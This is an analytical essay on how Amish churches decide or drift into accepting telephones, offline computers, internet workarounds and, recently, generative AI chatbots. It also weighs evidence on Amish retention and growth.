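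Nolt has better evidence that such an exchange can work. In 2015 he wrote that he had recently visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had decided to accept wireless home phones. Some members in each place had owned mobile phones and got rid of them. The replacement is a box that carries calls over the air to an old-fashioned cordless telephone, with service from a company such as Verizon or AT&T. It can run on a battery, so a builder can take it to a job site. Nolt calls this internet telephony, but from his description it is much the same as the black-box phone.

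Nolt says the districts acknowledged that a cordless telephone is easier to bring into a house than one in a booth. They relaxed the rule of 1910 somewhat to keep out text messages, video and the internet. That looks like a sensible trade, since a cordless telephone and its box are hard to hide. Nolt does not say how many districts made it or whether they have kept to it since.

A substitute is probably more likely to succeed if neighbouring churches adopt it together, because members can't then point to a more lenient district across the road. Around Arthur, Illinois, the bishops of 29 districts discussed communication devices at annual meetings and set guidelines for businesses, according to the Associated Press' *SPOTLIGHT* (2012). Lancaster's settlement is much larger and less coordinated. Amos Fisher, who owned a construction firm there, said in 2014 that the church on one side of a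 street might allow computers while the church on the other side forbade them.

Firms advertise other simplified technology to Plain customers in *The Plain Communities Business Exchange*, a trade journal. Ems found advertisements there for flip phones with no games, camera, internet or text messages, and for PcFreeMail, which turns emails into faxes. Each PcFreeMail customer has an email address. To send a message, the customer writes the recipient's address at the top of a page and faxes the page to a special number, and the service converts it into an email. Incoming emails print on the customer's fax machine, where family members or employees may see them.

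Daniel, the furniture maker, needed to see detailed blueprints, but PcFreeMail, through which he received his orders, could not handle high-resolution images. He installed a printer in his office and linked it to his dealers' computers so that they could send him drawings by printing them on his machine. He still had no computer or email account, but his office now had a direct connection to other firms' computers, which he had chosen the fax service to avoid.

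### The Classic word processor

Hoover's Classic is the best-known attempt to design a computer whose use cannot drift. Hoover repairs and resells woodworking machinery near Ephrata, in Lancaster County. In the late 1990s manufacturers stopped making the simple electronic word processors that many Plain businesses used, so he and some programmers built the Classic as a replacement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* dates it to 2004, and Ems dates it to 2005. He may have begun the work in 2004 and begun selling the computer in 2005.

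According to the early advertisement that Ems reproduces, the machine had no modem, phone port, internet connection, outside programs, sound, photographs or games. Owners could use the $798 machine to write documents, make simple drawings and run spreadsheets. Hoover said spreadsheets were the reason for the whole project, because Amish businesses used them for everything from stock lists to receipts. His team took free software and removed features such as the email address book. They locked the machine so that owners could not add programs, and installed 600 printer drivers so that owners would not need to add their own.

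Every Classic was identical, which Hoover thought was essential. He said that fifty personal computers in people's homes are fifty different systems, and that his children would find ways of using one that he knew nothing about. Uniformity also makes a church's job easier, because a congregation that has examined one Classic knows what all the others can do.

Hoover held a few meetings with interested business people before he started. "Probably made a mistake, we never asked the church for permission," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer. People queued to see the machine at an annual exhibition for Plain businesses. He guesses he has sold about 400 a year, which at a steady rate would be roughly 8,000 over twenty years, but he puts the total at only "a few thousand".

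Some communities banned the Classic because it came too close to the world of computers, and Hoover says he understands that perfectly. More often, communities started with the Classic but grew dissatisfied because Hoover would not let them add more programs. They made their own machines and "eventually drifted into the internet world". In 2014 advertisements, Deskmate offered six alternative models that ran Windows and the accounting program QuickBooks and could join a local network. One looked like a regular computer, one like a laptop and one like a tablet, but the other three had what the Classic's advertising called a "recognizable non-computer appearance".

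Hoover thinks the Classic is about the only machine of its kind still going because he has refused to make changes. But he does upgrade it. It now has a full business accounting system, computer-aided design and a program for planning trips, and by 2014 it had a larger screen and a far more powerful processor. By then the advertisement no longer listed what the machine lacked and instead promoted its power for the price. The upgrades are consistent with his original promise, because none of the new programs connects to anything. But a church that approved a word processor some years ago may now have members running most of an office on its successor.

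Hoover says critics regard him as "the bad boy", some because he sold computers at all and others because he would not connect them to the internet. He defends the Classic as a way to keep Plain people in their own small businesses and out of large factories, where he fears outside influence would be stronger. The argument resembles Dennis's about farm machinery and has the same weakness. Customers' demands went beyond spreadsheets, and Hoover admits that businesses like his are getting harder to run without the internet.

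### Noah's computers

The fullest account of an Amish business that went online comes from a man Ems calls Noah, a minister in Indiana who bought materials for a construction company he partly owned. He appears to be the man she called Amos in her 2014 article, since both lost $200,000 by underpricing goods and considered taking on a non-Amish majority owner.

Noah had been ahead of his church before. About twenty years earlier, when his church expected horses and people to do the work, he had attached a petrol engine to a corn picker. He harvested his own corn and his brother-in-law's, and they both got into trouble. "The next year, everyone had an engine hooked to their corn picker," he told Ems. When Noah asked his father why he had never tried it, his father said he had, but only once, when everyone else was still husking by hand.

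The plan for a majority owner fell through, and Noah and his colleagues looked for another way to get computers and broadband. As a minister, Noah had to set an example and could not lead the effort, so his partner Dan, who was not a minister, began buying the equipment. They expected someone to object, but not Dan's father, a bishop who worked at the company. He told them, "You know, we can't keep going like this."

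They solved the problem by giving all the computers and software to one of their suppliers, a man with a Mennonite background, on a handshake and without a contract. The computers stayed on the employees' desks. One of Noah's co-workers designed buildings on one screen and checked his email on another. The internet signal came by radio from an antenna in plain view on an Amish farm's silo, but only the company's employees could see that it subscribed, because the computers were in offices away from the shop floor.

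Noah compared this to the rule on cars, which he said churches had already extended to let businesses lease vehicles as long as a non-Amish person drove them. A hired driver, however, goes home at night and can refuse a trip. The supplier could in theory have walked in and claimed the computers, but Noah did not think he ever would, because the supplier had an interest in the company's success. Ems sees the arrangement as a deliberate way of making the business depend on someone else, but if neither side expects the supplier to claim the computers, it is hard to see what the business gave up.

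Noah found the arrangement a little silly, and he felt guilty about using the computers. Ems asked him whether it was perhaps meant to make him feel guilty, and so remind him of his values every day. He agreed that this was possible, but his agreement isn't strong evidence of the arrangement's purpose, since Ems suggested the idea.

Another firm in northern Indiana had to give up more. Its Amish owner bought machinery left behind in closed factories and sold it at auction. His church objected after he moved the auctions online. He then sold a real share of the company to two non-Amish investors, and the church as a whole approved. The investors met the staff about once a month to set goals but did not run the business from day to day. By the time Ems visited, the firm was selling about $1.9 million worth of parts a year on a popular auction site.

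### How a practice gets ahead of the rules

In most of these episodes, someone used the device before the church discussed it. Noah's corn picker is the simplest case, but the business telephones that Smucker remembered spread the same way. Once a dozen shops have telephones, a member who objects is asking a dozen neighbours to give something up, and the leaders of 1910 found that such a request can go badly.

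People then defend each new device by comparing it with the last one. The mobile phone was acceptable because the business landline had been, and Noah's computers were acceptable because leased vehicles had been. Each comparison is reasonable on its own, but it relies on what the two devices share and leaves out what is new. A church can therefore change a great deal in small steps, as a Lancaster congregation did in going from a phone booth in a field to a smartphone, without anyone having to defend the whole change.

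Sometimes practice drifts because manufacturers add features that members did not seek. A builder who replaced a worn-out mobile phone after 2007 might get one with a camera and internet access, and could truthfully say that his church had tolerated his old phone for years. Hoover locked the Classic to prevent this kind of change, and the black-box phone prevents it by having no screen. Devices that run ordinary commercial software are much more vulnerable to it.

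Small devices are also hard to notice. Umble pointed out to Rheingold that everyone in the community could once see from the telephone and power lines who was connected, but that a mobile phone gives no such sign. Wetmore describes the consequence in *We're becoming a bit more Amish*: "It's hard to follow the rules when you can't be caught breaking them."

The bishops' spokesman in 2007 was more hopeful. He said that young people had for years owned cars and given them up when they joined the church, and he expected them to do the same with mobile phones. But a phone is easier than a car for a baptised member to hide. By 2014, according to Nolt, many of the parents who worried about their teenagers' phones had mobile phones themselves.

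Much of the pressure comes from customers and from the firms that serve Amish businesses. A printing company in northern Indiana put furniture makers' catalogues online behind a password, which its owner regarded as a step towards full use of the internet. His parents had left the Amish when he was a baby, and he asked his Amish cousins in business which services people were not yet ready for. When a rival began offering his customers websites, he phoned them all to say they didn't have to have one, but he made websites too. He also told Ems about a bishop who had left the local merchants' association about twenty years earlier because it was putting its brochure online. The bishop now had a website for his own business, apparently with the help of a son who was not Amish.

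Church leaders could intervene at any of these points, but they have good reason to wait, because an open confrontation can divide a congregation. Martin's deacon pleaded for the concession of 1907 to prevent such a division, and Aaron's congregation probably left things as they were in 2014 for similar reasons. Waiting keeps the peace for a while, but some families build their livelihoods around the internet and others grow more alarmed by it. If Hoover's split comes, decades of waiting will probably have contributed to it.

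### Negotiation or loopholes?

Ems met people "time and again" who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it. One of them, Noah, was a minister with a smartphone, email and a Facebook account. He believed that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. He followed what he called the three Cs: conviction, or modelling the right behaviour; confession, or asking others to hold him to account; and contrition, or admitting mistakes.

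Ems defends such people on the grounds that the formal rules are only part of how a church governs technology. Leaders also teach proper use in private and public conversations, members look to older arrangements such as the car rule for guidance, and using a device in an Amish way marks a person as Amish. Members may adapt within those limits, and the details are constantly being negotiated.

Hoover takes a less generous view. He says the Lancaster Amish "found loopholes" that let them have mobile phones and smartphones, but he gives no example. He is not a neutral witness, since he is not Amish and makes his living from a machine that cannot go online. Still, he has sold computers to Plain businesses for two decades and has seen many customers switch to computers that can go online. Ems worked in Indiana and relied heavily on business people, so the two may partly be describing different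 places.

Old Order people had the same argument among themselves long before either of them. According to Umble's 1996 book on the telephone, which Rheingold quotes, some saw the relaxation of telephone rules as "uncontrollable drift" that the church must halt, while others saw practical choices that held the community together economically.

Ems is right that Noah's case involved a negotiation. Dan's father objected, and the owners took him seriously enough to change the arrangement. But in a negotiation, the person who objects normally has a chance of getting what he wants. Dan's father had said that they could not keep going like this, and they kept going, with the same computers on the same desks. There is also no sign that the rest of the congregation had a say. The auction firm fits her account much better, because the church objected, the owner gave up part of his company and the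 church then agreed.

Amish leaders in Lancaster County have not agreed to smartphones, and Hoover says they are still working through the matter. Members there who own one are acting before their church has decided. "Loophole" may be too generous a word for a phone that the Ordnung plainly forbids, since using a loophole means complying with the wording of a rule.

### Telling drift from a decision

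An outsider who sees an Amish man with a mobile phone cannot tell from the phone alone whether his church decided to allow it or practice drifted. One sign of a decision is that members can say what their church decided and where the limits are. The girl at the softball game could not point to any permission, whereas the painter with the foreman's phone could have recited his. Another sign is that members had to give something up, because drift only adds technology, while a group that is choosing will sometimes remove it. People also tend to use an approved device in front of the neighbours.

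| Case | Who decided | What people gave up | Open use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home telephones, Lancaster, 1910 | Bishops and ministers | The telephones | Does not apply |
| Telephones in Lancaster shops after 1970 | Nobody at first; some bishops later gave permission | Nothing | Apparently |
| Mobile phones in Lancaster, 2007 | Nobody; bishops disapproved | Nothing | Often hidden |
| Wireless home phones, by 2015 | Church districts | Mobile phones | Yes |
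| Noah's computers | The owners, after one bishop objected | Ownership on paper | No |
| Online auctions, northern Indiana | The owner first, then his church | A share of the company | Largely |

By these signs, the first case and the wireless home phones were deliberate changes, and the mobile phones of 2007 were drift. Noah's computers were mostly drift. The shop telephones and the online auctions began without approval and gained it later, though only the auctioneer faced consequences. The Classic began similarly, but the outcome varied because some communities examined it and rejected it.

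None of these signs is conclusive evidence of drift. The Ordnung is mostly unwritten, so a church may have reached a real understanding even if nobody can say when. A member may keep an approved phone out of sight to be polite to a stricter neighbour, as Ben did with his flip phone. A church may also deliberately leave a rule vague while it watches what happens, which looks just like drift for the first year or two.

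It is therefore worth checking later whether the limits have held. If the painter's mobile phone was still in the foreman's truck after ten years, his bishop's decision had lasted. If it had moved to the kitchen and nobody could remember discussing it, the bishop's permission had been real, but practice had drifted beyond it.

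## Generative AI in Amish communities

A few Amish business people now use generative AI, software such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that writes text or computer code on request. They reach it through internet connections and telephones that their churches had already allowed. Most of the evidence comes from one article, Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, May 2026), which is mainly about one extended family in Holmes County, Ohio.

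### The Wengerds

German visited Daniel Wengerd, a business owner and Old Order minister, one Sunday after church. Daniel's wife, Mary Ellen, read aloud a Valentine he had written with ChatGPT and teased him about the fancy phrasing. When she first read it, she had thought, "This is so not my husband." Daniel protested that he had made a couple of changes. She was still touched by the note and supposed he had been short of time.

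The family's other uses are more ordinary. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, which quotes German at length, reports that Amish users have AI improve their emails to clients, review contracts and track production figures. Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* adds that they use it to draft contracts and make spreadsheets. Daniel's cousin Ian owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 employees, which does state, federal and private work. He started testing the chatbot soon after it came out and gradually decided that "this could actually be a good thing".

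The Wengerds were used to new machinery. The family ran Pioneer Equipment, a maker of horse-drawn implements, for many years, and Amish America had previously reported on the firm's use of robotics.

Daniel's church forbids smartphones and social media and keeps the usual Old Order rules on cars, televisions and the grid. It allows electric bicycles, flip phones, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. As a minister, Daniel took part in the decisions about the newer devices, and he told German, "We're not just opening the door to anything."

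That may be true of everything on the list, but AI isn't on it. The church decided to allow filtered internet access, and ChatGPT seems to have come in with it, much as mobile phones came in as a version of the business landline. Nobody appears to have given anything up in exchange. Daniel doesn't hide what he does, though. He discussed it with a national magazine in front of his family. His congregation may regard a chatbot as one more business website, or nobody may have raised the subject yet. Any member who objected would do so knowing that one of the ministers uses it.

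### Fewer than 2,000 people

Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, gave German the only available estimate of how common generative AI use is. He thought that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County had internet access, and that fewer than 10% of those had tried generative AI. Amish America applied his figures to the whole settlement of about 40,000 people, which means fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5%, had tried it.

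Both of Yoder's figures are upper limits, so the real number could be much lower. If a third of the settlement were online and one in twenty of those people had tried AI, that would be fewer than 700 people.

The estimate is weak. Yoder knows the community well, but he was giving an impression that wasn't based on a survey. He was also talking about the county, and the settlement extends beyond it. The 40,000 includes children. If they make up about half of the settlement and Yoder meant only adults, the limit falls to 1,000. Someone who has tried a chatbot once may never have used one again.

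Other errors would make the estimate too low. Amish America was not sure that the estimate accounted for young people, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than their parents do. Some people may also use generative AI without knowing it. A reader of Ethics Alarms, the blog that accused the Amish of hypocrisy over the article, pointed out that ordinary office software now includes generative AI, so Amish people who work in offices and factories may come across it.

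Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the article's publicity. The summary on ponder's page recommending the article, *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, describes "some sects" in the county as "all-in on ChatGPT". German writes more carefully of "one clan of early adopters". The settlement has nearly 270 church districts, and Daniel's is one of them. When another reader of Ethics Alarms objected that the reporter had talked to one family, the blogger replied that the reporter had uncovered "a widespread practice". Yoder's figures support the reader more than the blogger.

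### A chatbot on a flip phone

Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor. When his employer asked him to research an excavating machine, he had no computer to hand, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone. Callers can ask a synthetic voice whatever they would have typed. Lewis's church bans smartphones but allows his phone, a rugged model from Sunbeam Wireless, which markets to people who don't want to be constantly online. German had never heard of the number. When he tried it later, the voice was so lifelike that he felt slightly spooked and hung up.

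OpenAI opened its 1-800-ChatGPT phone line in December 2024. Digital Trends' *Yes, it's real* reported that anyone in the United States with a telephone line could call, and that the company wanted to make its technology available to as many people as possible. The service was still available in early September 2026, according to OpenAI's help page, *1-800-ChatGPT*. Callers need no account and get 30 free minutes a month. The company describes the service as experimental, says it may change the limit, and stores calls for a time in case it needs to review them.

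A church that bans smartphones but allows flip phones relies on the simpler phone to keep the internet out. That works as long as a service needs a screen or an internet connection at the user's end. Lewis's phone only had to carry his voice, because the computing happened on OpenAI's machines. His church's rule about devices therefore did not apply, and German mentions no rule that he broke.

Other safeguards fail in the same way. A filter on an office computer does not block a telephone call to a chatbot. The Classic, Allen Hoover's offline computer, cannot connect to a chatbot, but its owner can call one from the telephone on the same desk, or even from the shared booth at the end of a farm lane.

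People still have to walk to the phone booth, and a neighbour may be waiting to use it, which discourages long conversations. A flip phone goes everywhere with its owner, so the century-old compromise of the booth happens to limit the use of a voice chatbot better than the recent ban on smartphones does.

A church could close the gap by making a rule about the service instead of the device. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026), an essay by the historian Dixie Dillon Lane, argues that AI products now appear too quickly for anyone to judge them one by one. A community that once considered hooks, laces and buttons separately might now have to decide about fasteners in general. Her model is how the Amish treated cars. They rejected owning and driving them as a category, which left them free to work out when they might ride in one. A church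 that followed her advice would first decide whether its members should consult chatbots at all, and then consider exceptions, perhaps for research at work. The same rule would apply whether Lewis asked his question by voice or on a screen.

Lane was writing for people who are not Amish, and she does not report that any Amish church has done this. She seems right about where the rule should apply, but it would be harder to enforce than the rule on cars, because neighbours can see a car in the yard but can't tell a call to a chatbot from any other call. If an office program includes AI, even a member who wants to obey the rule may not know whether he is breaking it.

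### Refusals and statements on AI

Most Amish people do without AI, and many have never had to refuse it. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Today's Amish Are Plain, Not Simple* describes the Swartzentrubers as living without electricity or running water. Their rules exclude AI, though they made them long before it existed. The same is true of churches that forbid computers and keep telephones at a distance. The Plain communities that banned even the Classic are unlikely to accept a chatbot. Other Amish people haven't come across AI. "This is unheard of for me and yes, I am Amish," a reader called Mary wrote to Amish America about the telephone number. The 95% or more of the settlement who had not tried AI must include both people who would object to it and people who would try it if someone showed them how.

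By early December 2026 there was no public report of an Amish church ruling on AI. Churches may well have made some, since congregations do not announce their decisions to outsiders. A bishop could have told his members at the autumn counsel meeting not to use chatbots without anyone outside the district hearing about it.

The nearest thing to a Plain position comes from the Compass Foundation, which sells internet filters. Businessmen from Mennonite communities founded it in 2014 to provide internet safeguards shaped by the values of Plain churches. In an undated statement of its beliefs, the foundation declares that "forming dependent relationships with artificial intelligence diminishes God's design" for people's spiritual, social and intellectual wholeness. This is close to the outsiders' "Amish test", but it objects to depending on AI, not to every use. The foundation would probably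 allow Ian's emails and disapprove of someone who turned to a chatbot for company or for all his opinions. The statement binds no church, but Compass can act on it by blocking websites.

Conservative Anabaptists had been discussing AI for some time. By 2024, the podcast Anabaptist Perspectives had released an episode, *How do we live well in a world of AI*, about what AI might mean for church life and whether it threatened humanity.

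The most detailed objections come from Mennonites who are not Plain. *Five things Friday roundup*, an August 2026 article by Alisha and Josh Garber, describes how the couple spent a year moving away from casual use of generative AI. In May 2025 they had used ChatGPT to turn a family photograph into Muppets. They came to object that companies build AI on stolen creative work, and that data centres use water and heat up neighbourhoods, including in their own city, Phoenix. They also worried about dependence. Josh had met someone who could not form an opinion without consulting AI, and the couple asked what Christian freedom means when "a growing part of your mind is becoming beholden to something else".

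Josh Garber manages the website of the Mennonite Central Committee, a relief and development agency, and also helped write its AI policy. The agency still uses AI, but only in ways that fit its stated values, and it continues to discuss the policy. Garber recommends that other religious groups write their own policies, and cites a 1999 article by a technology writer who had visited the Amish. The article is evidently Rheingold's, so other Anabaptists are now using an outsider's account of Amish practice to help them decide what to do about AI. The Wengerds did not raise the Garbers' objections to theft and environmental damage when they spoke to German, and those objections would apply even to a user who never became dependent on AI.

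### How dependent are the users?

The Wengerds' remarks are mostly about compulsion and competitive necessity. Generative AI's effects on outside dependence and mutual dependence largely have to be inferred.

Lewis's brother John, a 19-year-old who sells chickens and manages property, gave the clearest account of compulsion. "I can't lay in bed for half an hour asking Chat stuff," he told German, according to Dupré. When he got home, he rode a horse or fed the chickens. John evidently thinks he would be tempted if he had the internet at home, so he keeps it at work. He is only one young man describing his own habits, but his explanation fits the reasons churches give for restricting tools by place.

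ChatGPT's telephone number weakens that protection. Everyone German interviewed carried a flip phone or another basic phone, any of which can call ChatGPT from a bedroom. The free allowance would cover exactly one of John's half-hour sessions a month, so for now one of the limits on his use at home is set by OpenAI, which can change it. Daniel's Valentine points to another weakness in rules about place. Even if he wrote it at his desk at work, he was using the office computer for his marriage rather than his job.

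Nobody in the family reported relying less on other people because of AI. The Valentine became a family joke, and Mary Ellen did not seem to feel cheated. But without AI, Lewis might have called a dealer or asked another contractor about the excavator, and an owner with a difficult contract might have shown it to an older relative in business. Chatbots could replace asking people for advice, much as the car replaced borrowing eggs. The Garbers saw something similar in churches, where AI-made flyers and images replace work that volunteers used to do together. The loss to the Amish community depends on whom its members used to ask, and would be small if they mostly asked outsiders such as lawyers and dealers.

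The users quoted did not discuss their dependence on OpenAI either. A chatbot user depends on a distant company instead of a local person he knows, and if he reaches the chatbot by telephone, the company can block his number. Other companies offer similar chatbots, so losing one would probably be only an inconvenience. The outside influence is harder to limit. A church can examine a website before allowing it through the filter, but it can't review all of a chatbot's answers in advance because the chatbot writes a new one each time.

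Ian told German that if he had to do business with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." This supports the claim that his company needs computers and the internet. Dupré takes him to mean technology in general, chatbots included, but Ian said only that the chatbot was useful. By Yoder's estimate, more than nine-tenths of the county's internet-connected Amish had not tried AI by the spring of 2026. Many of them presumably ran businesses, which is further evidence that businesses do not need AI to compete. That could change if customers come to expect the speed that AI makes possible, as they came to expect an immediate answer by mobile phone. Until then, Ian could probably go back to writing his own emails if he and his staff stay in practice.

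## Whether the limits achieve their purpose, and what they cost

Daniel Wengerd's church has approved several new technologies, and he is still a minister in it. Whether the church has lost anything by approving them depends on what its limits are for. Judging by what Amish people have told outsiders, the limits are meant to keep the community together. If they work, the community should last, most of its children should stay, and its members should keep relying on one another. Researchers have good figures on growth, usable figures on how many children stay, and very little evidence on how much members rely on one another.

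### Growing while losing a fifth of the children

The community has lasted and is growing. The Amish had 200 church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, according to the Young Center's *Population Growth*, and the Young Center estimates that the Amish population rose by 32% between 2017 and 2026. Hardly any of the growth comes from converts. According to Amish America's *Study*, the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff found 154 people who had joined in nearly a century. They searched 71 Amish directories for non-Amish surnames and asked two knowledgeable converts to fill in the gaps.

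Growth is still weak evidence that the limits work, because Amish families are so large. Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, against 1.5 for American women in general. Suppose 100 Amish women have 610 children between them, and a fifth of those children leave. The 488 who stay include about 244 women, so the next generation is nearly two and a half times as large as the last. If mothers are 28 on average when their children are born, the population doubles about every 22 years, which is roughly what the counts since 2017 show. (This ignores early deaths, which would slow it slightly.)

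At that birth rate, about two-thirds of Amish children would have to leave the community before its population stopped growing. A group whose women had 1.5 children each would shrink by a quarter every generation even if nobody left.

### How many stay

Researchers estimate the share of people who stay Amish mainly from directories that Amish communities publish about themselves. Anderson puts it at about 85%. His database mostly describes the years 2002 to 2011 and covers roughly 90% of the Amish of the time, but it omits many of the strictest groups. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) checked the database against a large federal survey, where they identified Amish households chiefly by language. The two sources gave almost the same number of births per woman, which gives some support to the directories but does not test the figure for people who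 leave.

The most detailed study of leaving is older. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used the 1993 directory for the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, to find out what had become of 3,768 grown children. Leaving had become much rarer:

| Year of birth | Men no longer Amish | Women no longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
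| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The figures combine people who never joined with people who left after baptism. If anything, they overstate the losses, because Greksa and Korbin counted as non-Amish anyone who was missing from the directory and whose parents gave no information. Some of those people had probably moved to another Amish settlement. The youngest group was only 25 to 35 years old in 1993, but most people who leave do so before that age. Losses fell similarly in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, from about 18% to 5% between 1920 and 1969.

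Leaving became rarer while the churches were relaxing their rules, which is hard to explain if strictness is what keeps people Amish. Farmers fell from 31% of Geauga household heads in 1973 to 17% in 1993, and by then 60% worked in factories, the lumber trade or construction. Factory work had once been grounds for excommunication. More contact with outsiders evidently did not draw young people away, although Greksa and Korbin had expected it to.

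Wage work may have helped families stay near their relatives. A farmer needs 40 to 60 acres of reasonably good land, while a factory worker needs only two to four acres of grazing for his horses, so many more families can live in the same settlement. If so, giving up a rule about work helped the community more than keeping it would have.

### Do stricter churches keep more of their young?

Stricter Amish affiliations seem to keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005, the Andy Weaver churches, which keep technology to a minimum, retained 97% of their children, the Old Order 86% and the New Order 60%. The paper draws on *An Amish Paradox*, Charles Hurst and David McConnell's 2010 book about the Holmes County settlement.

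But the New Order's traditional churches forbid the mobile phones that some Old Order districts permit, so the New Order is not simply the affiliation with the most technology. If phones drew young people away, the New Order should keep a larger share of them than the Old Order does, but it keeps a much smaller share.

Differences in shunning fit the figures better, because the Andy Weaver churches are the most ready to shun members who leave and the New Order churches the least. Choy (2016), in *Religion and the Family*, argues that affiliations differ more over shunning than over technology. The Lancaster County churches are in fellowship with the Andy Weaver churches of Ohio because both groups agree about shunning, although Lancaster permits more modern equipment.

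Greksa and Korbin cite interviews from 1962 and 1972 with 61 women in Lancaster, fewer than 10% of whose children had left the Amish. In Holmes County, where most churches shun less strictly than in Lancaster, another study estimated losses of 23% among people born between 1935 and 1944 and 15% among those born in the following decade. The Lancaster sample is too small to settle the question, but the comparison suggests that shunning affects whether people leave more than technology does.

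Choy, an economist, goes further and proposes a model in which the technology rules make young people less likely to stay. A child divides his time between paid work and caring for his parents. If he joins the church, he earns less, because the church limits his schooling and his tools. If he leaves, his parents can cut him out of their will and the community can shun him. He therefore joins when

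value of (low wage + inheritance) > value of (high wage + no inheritance) − cost of being shunned.

In this model, inheritance and shunning keep the child in the church despite the lower wage. Parents benefit from the low wage because a child who loses little pay by taking time off will spend more time looking after them. Threatening to disinherit a neglectful child would not work as well, since his parents love him and would not carry out the threat. But neighbours can see whether he has left the church, and can press his parents to punish him for leaving.

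The model explains the limit on schooling better than it explains the limits on technology. A church that wanted to hold down wages would not make its technology rules loosest at work. Still, Choy is right that a rule can strengthen ties between parents and children without making anyone more eager to join.

Several other pressures work in the same direction in every affiliation:

- Schooling ends at about 14. A survey of 812 Amish adults in Lancaster County, which Choy cites, found nobody who had gone beyond eighth grade. This limits the jobs a leaver can get.
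- The Amish speak Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, among themselves. Most also speak English, so language does not trap anyone, but it does mark who belongs. Of the 154 converts, 24 joined a small network in Maine that holds its services in English.
- People marry at around 21, close to the usual age of baptism, and an Amish couple must both be church members. Someone who is courting has a strong reason to join.
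- With so many children in each family, a person who leaves may be leaving half a dozen brothers and sisters.

Donald Kraybill's explanation gives technology a role. He said in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* that conservative families live in more secluded places and that their restrictions make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Progressive families already live much like members of the related churches that permit cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children. This is plausible, and I expect a young man who has never used a computer to find leaving harder than one who uses a computer every day. But seclusion, shunning and limits on technology tend to go together, so the affiliation figures cannot separate their effects.

 

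Strict churches also grow faster. In *Amish Population Pyramids*, Colyer, Stein and colleagues used the 2010 Holmes County directory to chart each affiliation by age and sex. The Andy Weaver and Old Order charts had the broad base of a fast-growing population, while the New Order chart was close to that of a stationary one. They connect this with a common finding in the sociology of religion that strict churches outgrow accommodating ones. Birth rates explain part of the gap, though. According to *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio*, New Order women aged 45 and over had borne an average of 5.76 children and Old Order women 6.09, and the average rose with the strictness of the group.

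### Do members rely on one another?

Plenty of evidence shows that Amish people help each other, but hardly any measures how much. Choy describes an alms fund in each district and says wealthier members may have to give poorer ones interest-free loans for a house or a business. Members usually refuse food stamps and other government aid, and federal law exempts them from Social Security. He concludes that it is unclear whether this mutual aid protects members more or less than the public programmes it replaces.

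The technology rules are only one possible cause of mutual dependence among the Amish. People who have no state pension will turn to their relatives and their church whether or not they own a car. A better test would count visits, loans and days of shared work before and after a district changed a rule, and compare the results with those from a neighbouring district that did not. Without such a test, the claim that the limits preserve mutual dependence rests on the accounts of Amish people, who are well placed to know but have also promised to uphold the rules.

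### Ems, Jantzi and the internet

The people in the Geauga study made their choice long before smartphones existed, and Anderson's database mostly covers the years before Amish teenagers commonly had them. The retention figures are therefore little evidence of the internet's effect, and scholars disagree about what that effect will be.

Ems spent three years studying Indiana settlements and interviewed about 30 people she calls Amish thought leaders. She found that their workarounds kept technology at the margins of what mattered to them. The psychologist Charles Jantzi is much less optimistic. In a 2017 article on Amish youth and social media, he acknowledged that the Amish had a long record of taming new technologies but expected Facebook and its imitators eventually to undermine "values integral to Amish culture".

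*Tech-savvy Amish*, the historian David Weaver-Zercher's review of Ems's book in Anabaptist World, contrasts Ems's view with Jantzi's. Weaver-Zercher thinks Jantzi worries because smartphones are so easy to hide. He compares Ems's defence of discreet use to being told that his son respects his rules because the boy breaks them only when nobody is looking. Even so, he agrees with Ems that most Amish groups will come to terms with smartphones and that the strictest will reject them.

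Ems and Jantzi studied different people. The business owners Ems spoke to had already joined the church, married and built a livelihood among its members, so they could tell her how they managed the internet but not whether a 16-year-old with a Facebook account would join. Jantzi asked about the young, but his conclusion is a forecast, and the young people he wrote about had barely reached the age of baptism when he published it.

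Population counts will be slow to show who is right. If about 2% of the Amish turn 20 each year, that is some 8,400 people. If the share who stay fell from 85% to 70%, the churches would lose about 1,300 more people a year, while the total is growing by more than 10,000. That loss could easily go unnoticed for several years in estimates this rough. Church splits may become visible sooner. Amish America reports that several new church factions have formed in Lancaster County in recent years, some much more progressive than others, though it does not blame smartphones for them.

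A member's staying doesn't show that the limits achieved their purpose, either. Weaver-Zercher mentions an Amish man who regularly exchanges texts with a friend hundreds of miles away and wishes he did it less. "It's going to be the end of Amish life," the man wrote. Anyone counting members from a directory would include him among those who stayed. Ems is probably right that the Amish will survive the smartphone as a people, but Jantzi asked whether they would still hold the same values, which membership counts don't measure.

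### A small field with a few leading names

Better research might have narrowed this disagreement. In *Seventy-Five Years of Amish Studies, 1942 to 2017*, Anderson (2017) traced the citations among 983 scholarly works on the Amish. The top 1% of works received 20% of the citations, and four scholars dominated the list: John Hostetler, Donald Kraybill, Steven Nolt and Gertrude Huntington. Anderson found few debates or driving research questions. He complained that scholars had repackaged the same few explanations for Amish survival for decades, mostly with weak theory and methods. He urged his colleagues to stop trying to protect or reform the Amish.

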